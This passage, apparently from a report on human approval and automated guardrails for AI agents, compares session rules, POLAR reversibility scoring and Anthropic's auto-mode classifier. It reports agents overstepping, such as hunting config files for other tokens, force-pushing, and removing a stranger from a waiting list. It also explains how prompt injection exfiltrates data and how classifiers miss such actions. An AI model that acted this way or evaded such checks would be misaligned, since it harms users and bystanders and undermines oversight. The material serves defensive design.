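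Removing any one of the three abilities stops the attack. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in many products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Willison reports that the makers usually fixed them by blocking the way data could leave. A company that combines tools from several makers has to do this itself. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers write that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

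A platform can also scan incoming text for hidden instructions, but Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. An attacker can keep rewording the message. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time.

### A rule that tracks the session

A session rule doesn't try to recognise an attack. It records what the agent has read and becomes stricter about what the agent may send. Waghmare and Sufi include such a rule, called a session guard, in the software for their reversibility classes. In pseudo-code, it works roughly like this:

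```
when the agent makes a call:
    if the call can send data out
       and the session has already read data
       and any destination is not on the approved list:
        treat the call as irreversible and ask a person
    otherwise:
        apply the usual rule for this call

    if the call reads data:
        remember that the session has read data
```

A simpler rule requires a person's approval for every call that writes and allows every call that reads. But some reads also send data. When the agent opens a web page, it sends the page's address to the site's operator. If the address contains a customer's phone number, the operator receives the number, even though the call counts as a read.

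### The replay of 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi's replay, which found little benefit from saving copies, also compared several approval rules. It covered 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Test designers had planted hostile instructions in 949 of the runs, and the attack succeeded in 47 of those. The researchers could link 29 of these successful attacks to a particular action. They then worked out which calls each rule would have held for approval.

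| Rule | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits counted as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Earlier version that treated every web visit as irreversible | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard held 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more approval requests. But when the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard and the rule held the same number of attack actions.

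The last row shows that session tracking contributed little. The earlier version asked about every web visit, whatever the agent had read before, and it also held all 29 actions. Tracking the session avoided only seven of 1,911 requests. The replay therefore supports counting a web visit as a possible way for private data to leave. It offers much less support for tracking sessions, though tracking might matter more for agents that browse a lot before they touch any private data.

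All 11 extra actions came from simulated tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. In the banking and office tasks, the two rules held the same attacks. The airline, retail and telecoms runs contained no attacks, and both rules required the same number of approvals there. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well a session guard would protect a customer-service agent.

A perfect score on 29 cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. The cases weren't a random sample, because the researchers had to leave out 18 successful attacks that they couldn't link to an action. Even with a random sample, a rule that misses 10% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 29.

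Holding an action also doesn't stop it unless a reviewer refuses it. If reviewers refused 45% of these requests, the rate for an ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, about 13 of the 29 attacks would fail. Reviewers would also have many requests to check, because only 119 of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent originally succeeded would have finished without an approval request under the session guard.

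### Rules about who may receive what

If the retailer's support agent sends its own replies, it needs all three dangerous abilities, because its job is to read customer records, read emails from strangers, and write back to them. A rule against combining the three would stop it from working. A list of approved recipients doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker may be the person whose complaint the agent is answering, and her address is on the list.

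A finer rule checks which records each recipient may see. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that marks every private record at the start and tracks which records contributed to each piece of text. Before an outgoing call, a program outside the model compares those records with the recipient's permissions. To receive a summary of two records, the recipient needs permission for both, so the agent can't remove the restriction by rewording the text. The retailer's agent could then tell the daughter about her own order but not about her mother's.

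This method is a form of information-flow control. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several such methods, including CaMeL, which separates the agent's sequence of steps from the data it handles and restricts how outside data can influence its behaviour.

*Agenra* (2026) presents a rule checker with mathematical proofs for its core functions. The checker is meant to block forbidden calls even when the agent makes them deliberately. Like other rule checks, it can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. It also assumes that each tool does only what its description states. If the order system emails customers whenever a status changes, but its description leaves that out, the checker will treat a status update as purely internal.

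Flagging every call that outside text has influenced works badly, because outside text often influences legitimate work. Every refund the retailer pays, for example, starts with a customer's email. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested checks based on influence and found that settings that never flagged a harmless authorised action missed 62.5% of unauthorised ones with one model and 75% with another. Stricter settings caught more but also flagged legitimate calls.

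A company can also limit the private data that an agent reads. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes a setting that stops Claude from reading Microsoft 365 files and emails with labels the company has blocked, such as a label for confidential documents. Anthropic offers the setting only on a "best-effort basis", and the setting can't protect a confidential file that nobody has labelled.

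### A search for a way back

Session rules only limit disclosure, so they don't protect the daughter's record from deletion, which sends no data to anyone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for this kind of harm. Before the agent changes anything, the program searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change, and it blocks the call if it can't find a good enough one.

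POLAR uses a hand-written description of each tool and the current state of the data, which it rebuilds from the database and the agent's earlier calls. The description states what could reverse the tool's effects and places each effect in one of five tiers. A weight *w*, between 0 and 1, expresses how confident the description's author is.

| Tier | What the description states | Example | Score of the step |
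|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses this one | Archive and unarchive a ticket | *w* |
| T2 | The effect is reversible under a stated condition | Change a delivery date before the parcel ships | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool makes up for the effect at a known loss | Cancel an order for a fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace | Use a single-use certificate | 0 |
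| T5 | The tool has an effect outside the system | Send an email | 0 |

The score of a recovery plan is the score of its weakest step:

φ(plan) = min(φ(step 1), φ(step 2), …, φ(step *n*))

POLAR allows the call if the score is at least 0.80. Suppose the retailer's agent wants to order a replacement blender from a supplier that accepts cancellations for a fee. The author gave the cancellation tool a weight of 0.95 and counted the fee as a 15% loss. The score is 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81, so the order goes ahead. With a 20% loss, the score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and POLAR blocks the order. At this weight, the largest acceptable loss is just under 16%. If the agent's plan also includes an email to the supplier, that step and the whole plan score 0.

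Taking the minimum prevents several safe steps from hiding one irreversible step, but it doesn't account for losses that add up. Ten orders that each lose 15% get the same score as one. POLAR calculates a running total of losses, but uses it only to choose between recovery plans that have already passed. POLAR also uses a loss fixed in advance for each type of cost, so the score, like a reversibility class, doesn't reflect the amount at stake.

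The score is also less precise than its decimals suggest. Kang and colleagues found only four different scores (1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81) among 979 recovery plans that POLAR had accepted. In practice, it sorts calls into a few classes, much as the R0 to R4 scale does. A passing score doesn't prove that recovery would work, because POLAR never runs the undo steps or simulates the state they would start from.

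### POLAR's results in simulated customer service

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, field and method. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average score per task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
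| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Scores rose with POLAR in eight of the 18 cells. The two models that scored highest without it, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, did worse with it in five of their six cells. Technical errors removed many runs for some models, so the researchers also compared scores using only matching runs. In that comparison, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for four gains and four losses.

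The retail losses may have occurred because POLAR blocked actions that customers ask a shop to take. It most often blocked tools for returning or exchanging delivered goods, because their descriptions listed an outside effect. With gpt-oss-120B alone, it blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges. A return may well be hard to reverse, but blocking it leaves the customer's problem unsolved.

The airline gains don't show that the search helped. In one variation, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact reversals (T1). The airline descriptions contained none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. A weak model that attempts many wrong changes may score better simply because most of its changes are refused. The scores measure whether the agent completed its task, so they don't show how much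 harm POLAR prevented.

POLAR can prompt the user for consent instead of refusing, although Kang and colleagues had no reliable results for that setting. It checks for consent by searching the user's last three messages for words such as "yes", "okay" and "please". A customer who writes "please tell me the fee first" could therefore count as having agreed to pay it. Salesforce's sample code has a similar weakness, because the platform relies on the model to interpret a "yes".

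### A model that judges each call

Whether the customer wanted the return is a question about her words, and a fixed rule is poor at interpreting them. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code gives that task to a second language model. The design that Anthropic described in March 2026 sorts calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
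2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass this stage, which keeps the check fast. If the first stage flags a call, the second examines the same material and reasons through it before deciding. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

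The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a wrong decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, which could contain hidden hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when its input included both the explanations and the results.

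This protection has a drawback for business records. If the retailer's agent tried to delete record 48213, such a classifier would receive the request and the clerk's instructions, but not the two birth years that show the records belong to different people. It could still block the deletion because nobody had asked for one, but it couldn't detect the actual mistake.

The forbidden actions include destroying data, weakening security and using credentials the agent happened to find. One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the PocketOS case. An agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, which the rules prohibit.

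### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic measured errors on three sets of calls: 10,000 real calls by its employees, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
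| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. Anthropic chose convenience over caution, which is reasonable when someone can restore a file from version control. A company that checks bank transfers might prefer the first stage's error rates and have a person review the extra alarms.

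The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later.

Even a 0.4% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. If 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 calls include 10 dangerous ones. At the measured rates, the classifier would block about eight of them along with 40 harmless calls, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Most of these mistakes do little harm, because the agent can try another way.

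This also makes a customer's results hard to interpret. The payroll company Gusto found at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier works. But a 0.4% false alarm rate alone would produce at least one refusal in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls.

### Related consent and actual consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite shared work, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the classifier treated the request as consent. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried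 rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The same error could happen in an office. If the clerk writes "tidy up this customer's records", she may want the agent to correct a misspelt street name, but a classifier could treat this as permission to merge or delete records.

*OverAct* (2026) studies a related problem in agents that handle private data, such as a banking agent asked only to "check my balance". Under its standard, an agent oversteps if it uses any tool beyond the minimum that the user's words require. This standard is easy to score, but the researchers distinguish it from what a particular user would want. Some customers would also be glad to hear about an unpaid bill.

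The accuracy of a review can depend heavily on how a company sets it up. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses 40 scenarios, each with two cases in which an operation is authorised and two in which the same operation isn't. With one set-up, the reviewer gave usable, correct answers to all four cases in 34 scenarios. With three other set-ups, it did so in 22, 11 and none. A model that interprets a request correctly may still misjudge whether the operation is authorised.

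Anthropic has since instructed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks for them. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company can add its own prohibitions, like the one in the example deletion rule that never lets the agent delete a backup.

### The comparison of flagged production sessions

Some risk remains, and Anthropic warned in March that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Its August results, including the experiment with 1,053 testers, suggest that most human review isn't careful.

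In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). The sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that agreed to share data. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These shares cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often sessions in each mode were flagged. Suppose 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions were flagged. Serious harm would then occur in 63 per million manual sessions and 72 per million auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but can't establish it.

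Outside testers have also attacked the classifier, and Anthropic has used their findings to strengthen it. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Judging what a command does

An independent test suggests that auto mode is limited mainly by a lack of information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two sets of coding tasks, with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier. On 682 tasks with various risks, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs with auto mode, compared with 19.7% for the same agent without any approval. On 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. Auto mode ran in Claude Code and the unguarded agent ran in the researchers' own software, so the differences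 don't measure the classifier's effect alone.

The hidden-harm tasks are hard because the same command can have different effects in different folders. For example, `make clean` follows instructions in a separate file, so it deletes temporary files in one folder and the source code in another. A classifier that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command before judging it. It saves the current state, runs the command in an isolated environment without internet access, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code in their tests, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

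To find out what made the difference, the researchers varied the information they gave to the same reviewing model. They paired each of the 102 dangerous tasks with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
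| The same, and the effects that Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the harmless counterparts of the harmful commands. Predictions reduced harm even further but left the reviewer too uncertain to approve the harmless commands.

The timing of the check also mattered. Another system showed the agent its own file changes after each command and left it to undo any mistakes. Harm remained in 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks, mostly because the agent often didn't undo anything. On the first set of tasks, that system did slightly worse than having no approval, since an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

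A business platform could copy part of this method. A database can make a change provisionally, list the affected records and cancel it before it becomes final. The reviewer would then see that an update meant for one supplier had altered 400 suppliers. But an email or a payment leaves the system as soon as it runs. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such requests to a stand-in that records them and returns a placeholder answer. A company would have to build one for each outside service. Wu and colleagues tested only shell commands, and none of their tasks included an attacker who adapts to Caper, for example by delaying the harm until after the check.

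### Cost, audit trail and use with business records

Written rules run far faster than models. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a gateway for OpenClaw that checks each call against fixed rules in about 0.1 milliseconds, then sends most of the remaining calls to a small model, which takes about 800 milliseconds. The larger model that Wu and colleagues used took a median of 3.3 seconds per decision without the effects report and 3.2 seconds with it. Running each command in isolation added about half a second when the call went ahead. Model fees were $0.019 per task with the report and $0.017 without it.

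For rules and inverse searches, most of the work is done beforehand by staff, who have to decide which tools can send data out or describe what reverses each action. Kang and colleagues didn't measure how long this takes. A missing entry can also be dangerous. If a tool's description includes a way to undo its effect but omits an email it sends, POLAR may approve the call.

| | Session rule | POLAR | Auto mode |
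|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each check | Very low; no model call | Low; no model call | A model call for many actions, sometimes two |
| Preparation | Label the tools and list approved recipients | Describe every tool that changes data | Little to start; define trusted systems and extra prohibitions |
| What an auditor can see | What the agent had read and which recipient triggered the rule | The undo steps, or the step that failed | A written reason, which may not explain the decision correctly |
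| Same verdict for the same input | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Evidence from business tasks | Replay of recorded runs, with no attacks in customer service | Simulated customer service, with mixed results | Mostly coding |

If the retailer refuses a customer's return because of POLAR, an auditor can trace the refusal to one line in a tool's description and correct that line. A classifier's written reason is easier to read, but correcting the classifier requires changing its instructions and testing whether other decisions have changed too.

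Auto mode is the hardest of the three to transfer from coding to business records. WorkOS, which sells software for logins and access control, argues that a reader can see the danger in a command to delete files, but often can't in a request to a business system. The `make clean` example shows that commands can be unclear too, but WorkOS is right about business systems, because the request doesn't show what else the platform will do, such as send emails after a status update.

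The second tier of auto mode also relies on version control. If a company exempted edits to its business records in the same way, an agent could replace a supplier's bank details without any check.

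## Where to draw the line in practice

A company that lets some agent actions skip review has to decide which ones, and platform makers have already made part of that decision through their default settings. They give much the same written advice, but their defaults differ, so the same deletion may wait for a clerk's approval on one platform and run immediately on another.

### Where platforms place the line

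Atlassian's *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira* gives almost the same advice as AWS's three tiers, but for Jira, its work-tracking software. An agent may update a routine software component on its own, should notify someone about a change to shared settings, and needs approval before it touches a live system or deletes data.

AWS and Atlassian both leave it to customers to sort actions into tiers. AWS advises customers to write the tiers as policies that a gateway enforces, and to filter out plain violations automatically so that reviewers see only ambiguous requests. In Jira, a team can attach an agent to a transition, so that it runs when a work item moves from one status to the next, but the team has to add an approval step separately.

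Some products supervise AI agents by default. For ServiceNow, a platform for IT support and other internal services, the developer reference *AiAgent* lists "copilot" rather than "autopilot" as the default execution mode for each tool. These modes appear to correspond to the "supervised" and "autonomous" options in the product's forms. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* gives the same default for workflows that combine several agents. New agents from HappyFox, which makes help-desk software, also start in supervised mode.

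Other products ask the user for approval only if the builder sets this up. In Copilot Studio, the setting "Ask the end user before running" is off by default. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* recommends it for sensitive or regulated fields and for changes made on the user's behalf. In a roadmap entry dated September 1, Microsoft (2026) announced a stricter control, due for general release that month. Once the builder marks a tool, every call to it pauses until a person approves it, approves it for the session or denies it, regardless of the agent's instructions. At UiPath, an automation company, developers attach rules to individual tools. According to UiPath's *Custom guardrails*, a rule can log the call, remove fields from it, block it or escalate it to a person.

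Two ready-made agents show more specific choices. AWS's *Agent guardrail controls* covers FinOps Agent, a preview product that analyses what a company spends on AWS. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* covers an agent that resolves service requests, such as an employee's request for access to an app.

| Product | What runs without asking | What waits for a person | Who places the line |
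|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's three tiers (advice) | Low-risk, reversible actions; medium-risk ones with a notification | High-risk or irreversible actions | The customer, in written policies |
| AWS FinOps Agent | Reading; Slack posts; Jira changes in scheduled or event-based work | Jira issues and comments requested in chat or on demand | AWS |
| Jira workflows | Any step without an approval rule | Steps where the team adds approval | The team |
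| Request Resolver, autonomous mode | The whole plan, if the agent is confident | Steps in which the agent has low confidence | An administrator, then the agent |
| Copilot Studio | Tools that the builder hasn't marked | Tools that the builder has marked | The builder |
| ServiceNow | Tools that the builder sets to autonomous | Other tools, by default | The builder |
| UiPath | Calls that match no blocking or escalation rule | Calls that match an escalation rule | The developer |

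### Similar actions, different treatment

The only changes FinOps Agent can make outside itself are creating a Jira issue, commenting on one and posting a Slack message. In a chat, it asks the user to approve the two Jira actions but posts to Slack without asking. AWS gives no reason for the difference. Reversibility hardly explains it, since a mistaken comment is about as easy to delete as a mistaken message, and colleagues may read either before it is deleted.

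The same Jira issue needs no approval when the agent creates it on a schedule. AWS reasons that the user authorised such actions when setting up the automation. But the user authorised a type of action before any particular issue was written. AWS also makes the customer responsible for whatever the agent does.

Microsoft makes a similar distinction in Azure SRE Agent, which keeps cloud services running. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, its incident responses default to review, while scheduled tasks default to autonomous. The autonomous default suits the health checks and cost reports that Microsoft recommends running this way, which mostly read data, but it suits a nightly task that restarts servers less well. Both products skip approval when nobody is likely to be at the screen, whereas OpenAI advises against taking a sensitive action if nobody is available to review it.

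Administrators can't always work out the effective default from the documentation. Azure SRE Agent also has a global setting that caps the autonomy of every task, and it defaults to review. Microsoft's table shows that tasks can only use review when the cap is set to review, but the text below it describes teams that keep that cap and still make individual tasks autonomous. Another version of Microsoft's *Run modes*, on the product's own site, adds that the enforced approval gates cover operations on Azure infrastructure, as distinct from other actions. A company can try a harmless change to see whether the agent asks for approval.

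Atlassian recommends autonomous mode for requests to join groups or use apps because the steps are usually the same and sensitive data is unlikely to be present. Waghmare and Sufi put every change to access, including these, in R3, where an agent asks every time. Atlassian judges by how predictable the work is, while they judge by what it takes to recover from the agent's mistakes. Atlassian's approach seems fine for a lunch-club mailing list, but a routine request to join a group whose members can open payroll files could expose everyone's salary.

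Request Resolver pauses at low-confidence steps, even in autonomous mode. Atlassian writes that these "can include" deleting files, closing work items and sending external emails, which doesn't guarantee a pause before every deletion. Confidence is also a poor measure of reversibility, since the retailer's agent could have high confidence that the mother's and daughter's records described one person.

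ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* lets builders choose supervised or autonomous execution both for looking up records and for deleting them. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* suggests supervision for sensitive or critical actions, so the builder has to recognise them. A delete operation removes every record that meets a condition, so a badly written condition could delete thousands. ServiceNow's default limit of 10 automatic executions wouldn't prevent this because it counts executions, not records. The sample agent in the developer reference sets all three of its tools to autopilot, including one that writes to a database, so a developer who copies it loses the cautious default.

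By default, *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of the software hosting platform GitLab, lets tools that read data run without approval but requires approval for tools that write or delete. But the same documentation page gives "Always Allow" as the default for a tool that has no rule at any level. These statements are hard to reconcile, so it is safer for an administrator to set an explicit rule for each deletion tool.

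Microsoft 365 Copilot asks before it sends data to an outside plugin, even to look something up. Microsoft normally offers an "always allow" option for requests that fetch data, but not for those that create, change or delete it. The option spares the user many prompts, but a request that fetches data can also send a customer's details to an outside site, as the web visits in Waghmare and Sufi's replay did.

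UiPath can escalate a decision to a person through a guardrail or through the agent's prompt, and the guardrail is more reliable. It escalates every call that matches its rule. UiPath's *Escalations* describes the other method, in which the developer writes a prompt that tells the agent when to ask. That prompt is an instruction, so it can fail as the instructions did in the four deletion cases. UiPath can also store a person's answer and reuse it for a comparable case. This saves work when the cases are alike, but it also lets one approval cover actions that nobody has seen. For agents that handle sensitive or business-critical data, UiPath advises developers to use blocking rules in production.

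Who answers an approval prompt matters as much as the prompt itself. Copilot Studio's approval request appears in the channel where the agent works. An employee answers it if the agent is an internal assistant, but if a retailer's customers used such an agent directly, a customer might be approving her own refund. According to *Set up tool confirmation*, Creatio's customer-management software lets the company choose who approves, and one option is the user chatting with the agent. That user's approval can confirm what the user wants, but not that the company should agree to it.

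### Government guidance and what is binding

Governments issued guidance on agents in 2026 that mostly supports the same tiers but doesn't bind private companies. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced its framework in January, describing it as guidance that recommends measures (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, added case studies and new practices in May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

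IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes four levels of human involvement, adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

| Level | When a person approves | IMDA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | – |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps | Writing to a database; making a payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | At critical steps or failures | Deleting a database; paying more than a set amount |
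| Agent operates, human observes | Not during the task, though someone may audit it later | – |

The company chooses the level, and the choice can matter a great deal. Replacing a supplier's bank details is a database write, so it needs approval at the second level but might not at the third. IMDA recommends that companies define the points at which high-stakes or irreversible actions need approval, and regularly audit whether the oversight still works. It suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. Override rates alone don't show whether reviewers read what they approve, but response times help, since a reviewer who approves a full page of details in two seconds hasn't read it.

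Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released more restrictive guidance on May 1 (CISA, 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In its announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. A company that follows Singapore's framework could start with an agent that prepares large supplier payments for approval, but under the joint guidance it would start with a task where mistakes do less harm. In a July 24 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also described later steps, in which agents gain autonomy and privileges after lower-risk uses.

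The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, also from Australia, uses stronger language. Human oversight "must be maintained", and its measures include ways for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. But the addendum applies to government agencies, not private companies.

The binding rules come from general law. In the EU, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions already apply, and the AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. Atlassian warns customers, in wording that closely follows the GDPR's, not to use Request Resolver's autonomous mode for automated decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect" on people.

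### A rule for when approval pays

Neither the tiers nor the guidance gives a figure for "high-risk", but a rough calculation can supply one. The rule below is an illustration, and a company would need to replace most of the numbers with its own.

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action runs, *d* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *h* the cost of one review. The expected cost of each action is then:

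- without review: *p* × *L*
- with review: *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *h*

Review is cheaper when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *h*

Here, *d* is 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, and *h* is $1.50, the cost of three minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. The other figures are assumptions.

| Action | *p* | *L* | Expected loss without review | Loss that review prevents | Does a $1.50 review pay? |
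|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | 2% | $40 | $0.80 | $0.11 | No |
| Delete data without a backup | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50.00 | $6.80 | Yes |
| Delete data with a tested snapshot | 0.1% | $500 | $0.50 | $0.07 | No |

The unprotected deletion is worth reviewing, but review still leaves an expected loss of $43.20. A tested snapshot that cuts the loss to $500 reduces the expected loss to $0.50 without any review. Including the clerk's time, the reviewed deletion costs $44.70 on average, so the snapshot is the better choice if it costs less than $44.20 per deletion. Most snapshots should cost far less than that.

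These conclusions don't depend much on the testers' poor detection rate. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $0.80 on the refund, less than the $1.50 the review costs. For the unprotected deletion, a reviewer needs to catch just over 3% of the mistakes to be worth paying.

The cost of a review matters more for the refund. At the same wage, the 33 seconds that people took with Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt would cost about $0.28. Those participants refused 76% of unsafe requests, which would save $0.61 per refund, so review would now save more than it costs. But they also refused 14% of legitimate requests. If each wrong refusal costs the retailer $5 in extra calls and annoyed customers, that adds about $0.70 per request, and review again costs more than it saves. A fuller version of the rule would therefore add the cost of wrong refusals to *h*.

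The snapshot figure holds only if the restore works and someone notices the mistake while the copy still exists. If 1% of restores fail, the expected loss roughly doubles, to $1.00. If more than about 21% fail, review is worthwhile even with the snapshot, so the restore needs testing.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each action separately, but an agent's errors often have a common cause. Suppose the retailer's agent pays 1,000 refunds of $40 a day. If its errors are independent and occur at a rate of 2%, it makes about 20 mistakes a day and loses about $800. Now suppose it misreads the refund policy on 1 day in 50, gets every refund wrong that day, and makes no mistakes on the other days. The average loss is still $800 a day, but the retailer loses $40,000 in a single day. A rule based on averages treats these two cases the same, so it doesn't limit the loss on a bad day as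 a daily cap on refunds would.

*L* usually includes only the company's own losses. In August 2026, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* described an agent that had removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The person who lost the place had no part in the task, so a calculation of the user's gains and losses would omit the harm to that person. In its notice on the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended having a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions.

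Attackers also make *p* unreliable. With an ordinary error rate of 2%, review saves more than it costs only for refunds above about $551. A fraudster who discovers that limit will repeatedly ask for $500. All her requests are wrong, so an error rate measured on honest customers doesn't apply to her.

A company should first exclude from the calculation any action whose harm money can't repair, such as disclosing a customer's medical history. It should also exclude legally restricted decisions, because showing that review costs more than it saves doesn't justify automating them. It should then cap the total that the agent can lose in a day and apply the rule only to the remaining actions.

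### How a class of action earns more autonomy

The rule needs an error rate, which a company doesn't have when it installs an agent. A dry run can provide one. The platform records the refund the agent would have paid but doesn't pay it, so the agent's mistakes can't harm the customer. A clerk decides the same case without seeing the agent's proposal, which avoids automation bias, and someone compares the two decisions. When they differ, another person should decide which was right, since the clerk makes mistakes too.

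A dry run doesn't show what would have happened after the call, such as an automatic email. To see those effects, a company needs a test system or a small live trial. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends simulations, staged execution or stricter approval when a company can't guarantee that it can reverse a change.

For Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft suggests a simpler method. A team observes the agent in review mode for two to four weeks, then lets it take the kinds of action that reviewers consistently approved without asking for approval. However, consistent approval may reflect inattentive reviewers rather than a reliable agent. Suppose the agent proposes 200 restarts and 10 of them are wrong. If reviewers have a 13.6% chance of rejecting each wrong one, there is a 23% chance that they approve all 200, giving a perfect record to an agent that is wrong 5% of the time.

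Setting an error threshold makes the decision less dependent on impressions. Suppose the retailer accepts an expected loss of $1 per action. The highest acceptable error rate is then 1/*L*, with *L* in dollars. If a careful check of *n* randomly chosen cases finds no errors, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. It therefore needs roughly 3 × *L* checks with no errors found.

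| Action | *L* | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $40 | 2.5% | About 120 |
| Deletion with a tested snapshot | $500 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Deletion without a backup | $50,000 | 0.002% | About 150,000 |

A retailer that deletes 20 records a day would need more than 20 years to reach the number of deletions in the last row. In practice, a company can't rely on a good track record to justify fully automating a rare and very costly action. It has to keep a person involved or make the action less costly, for example by taking a snapshot, which shortens the wait to about 75 days.

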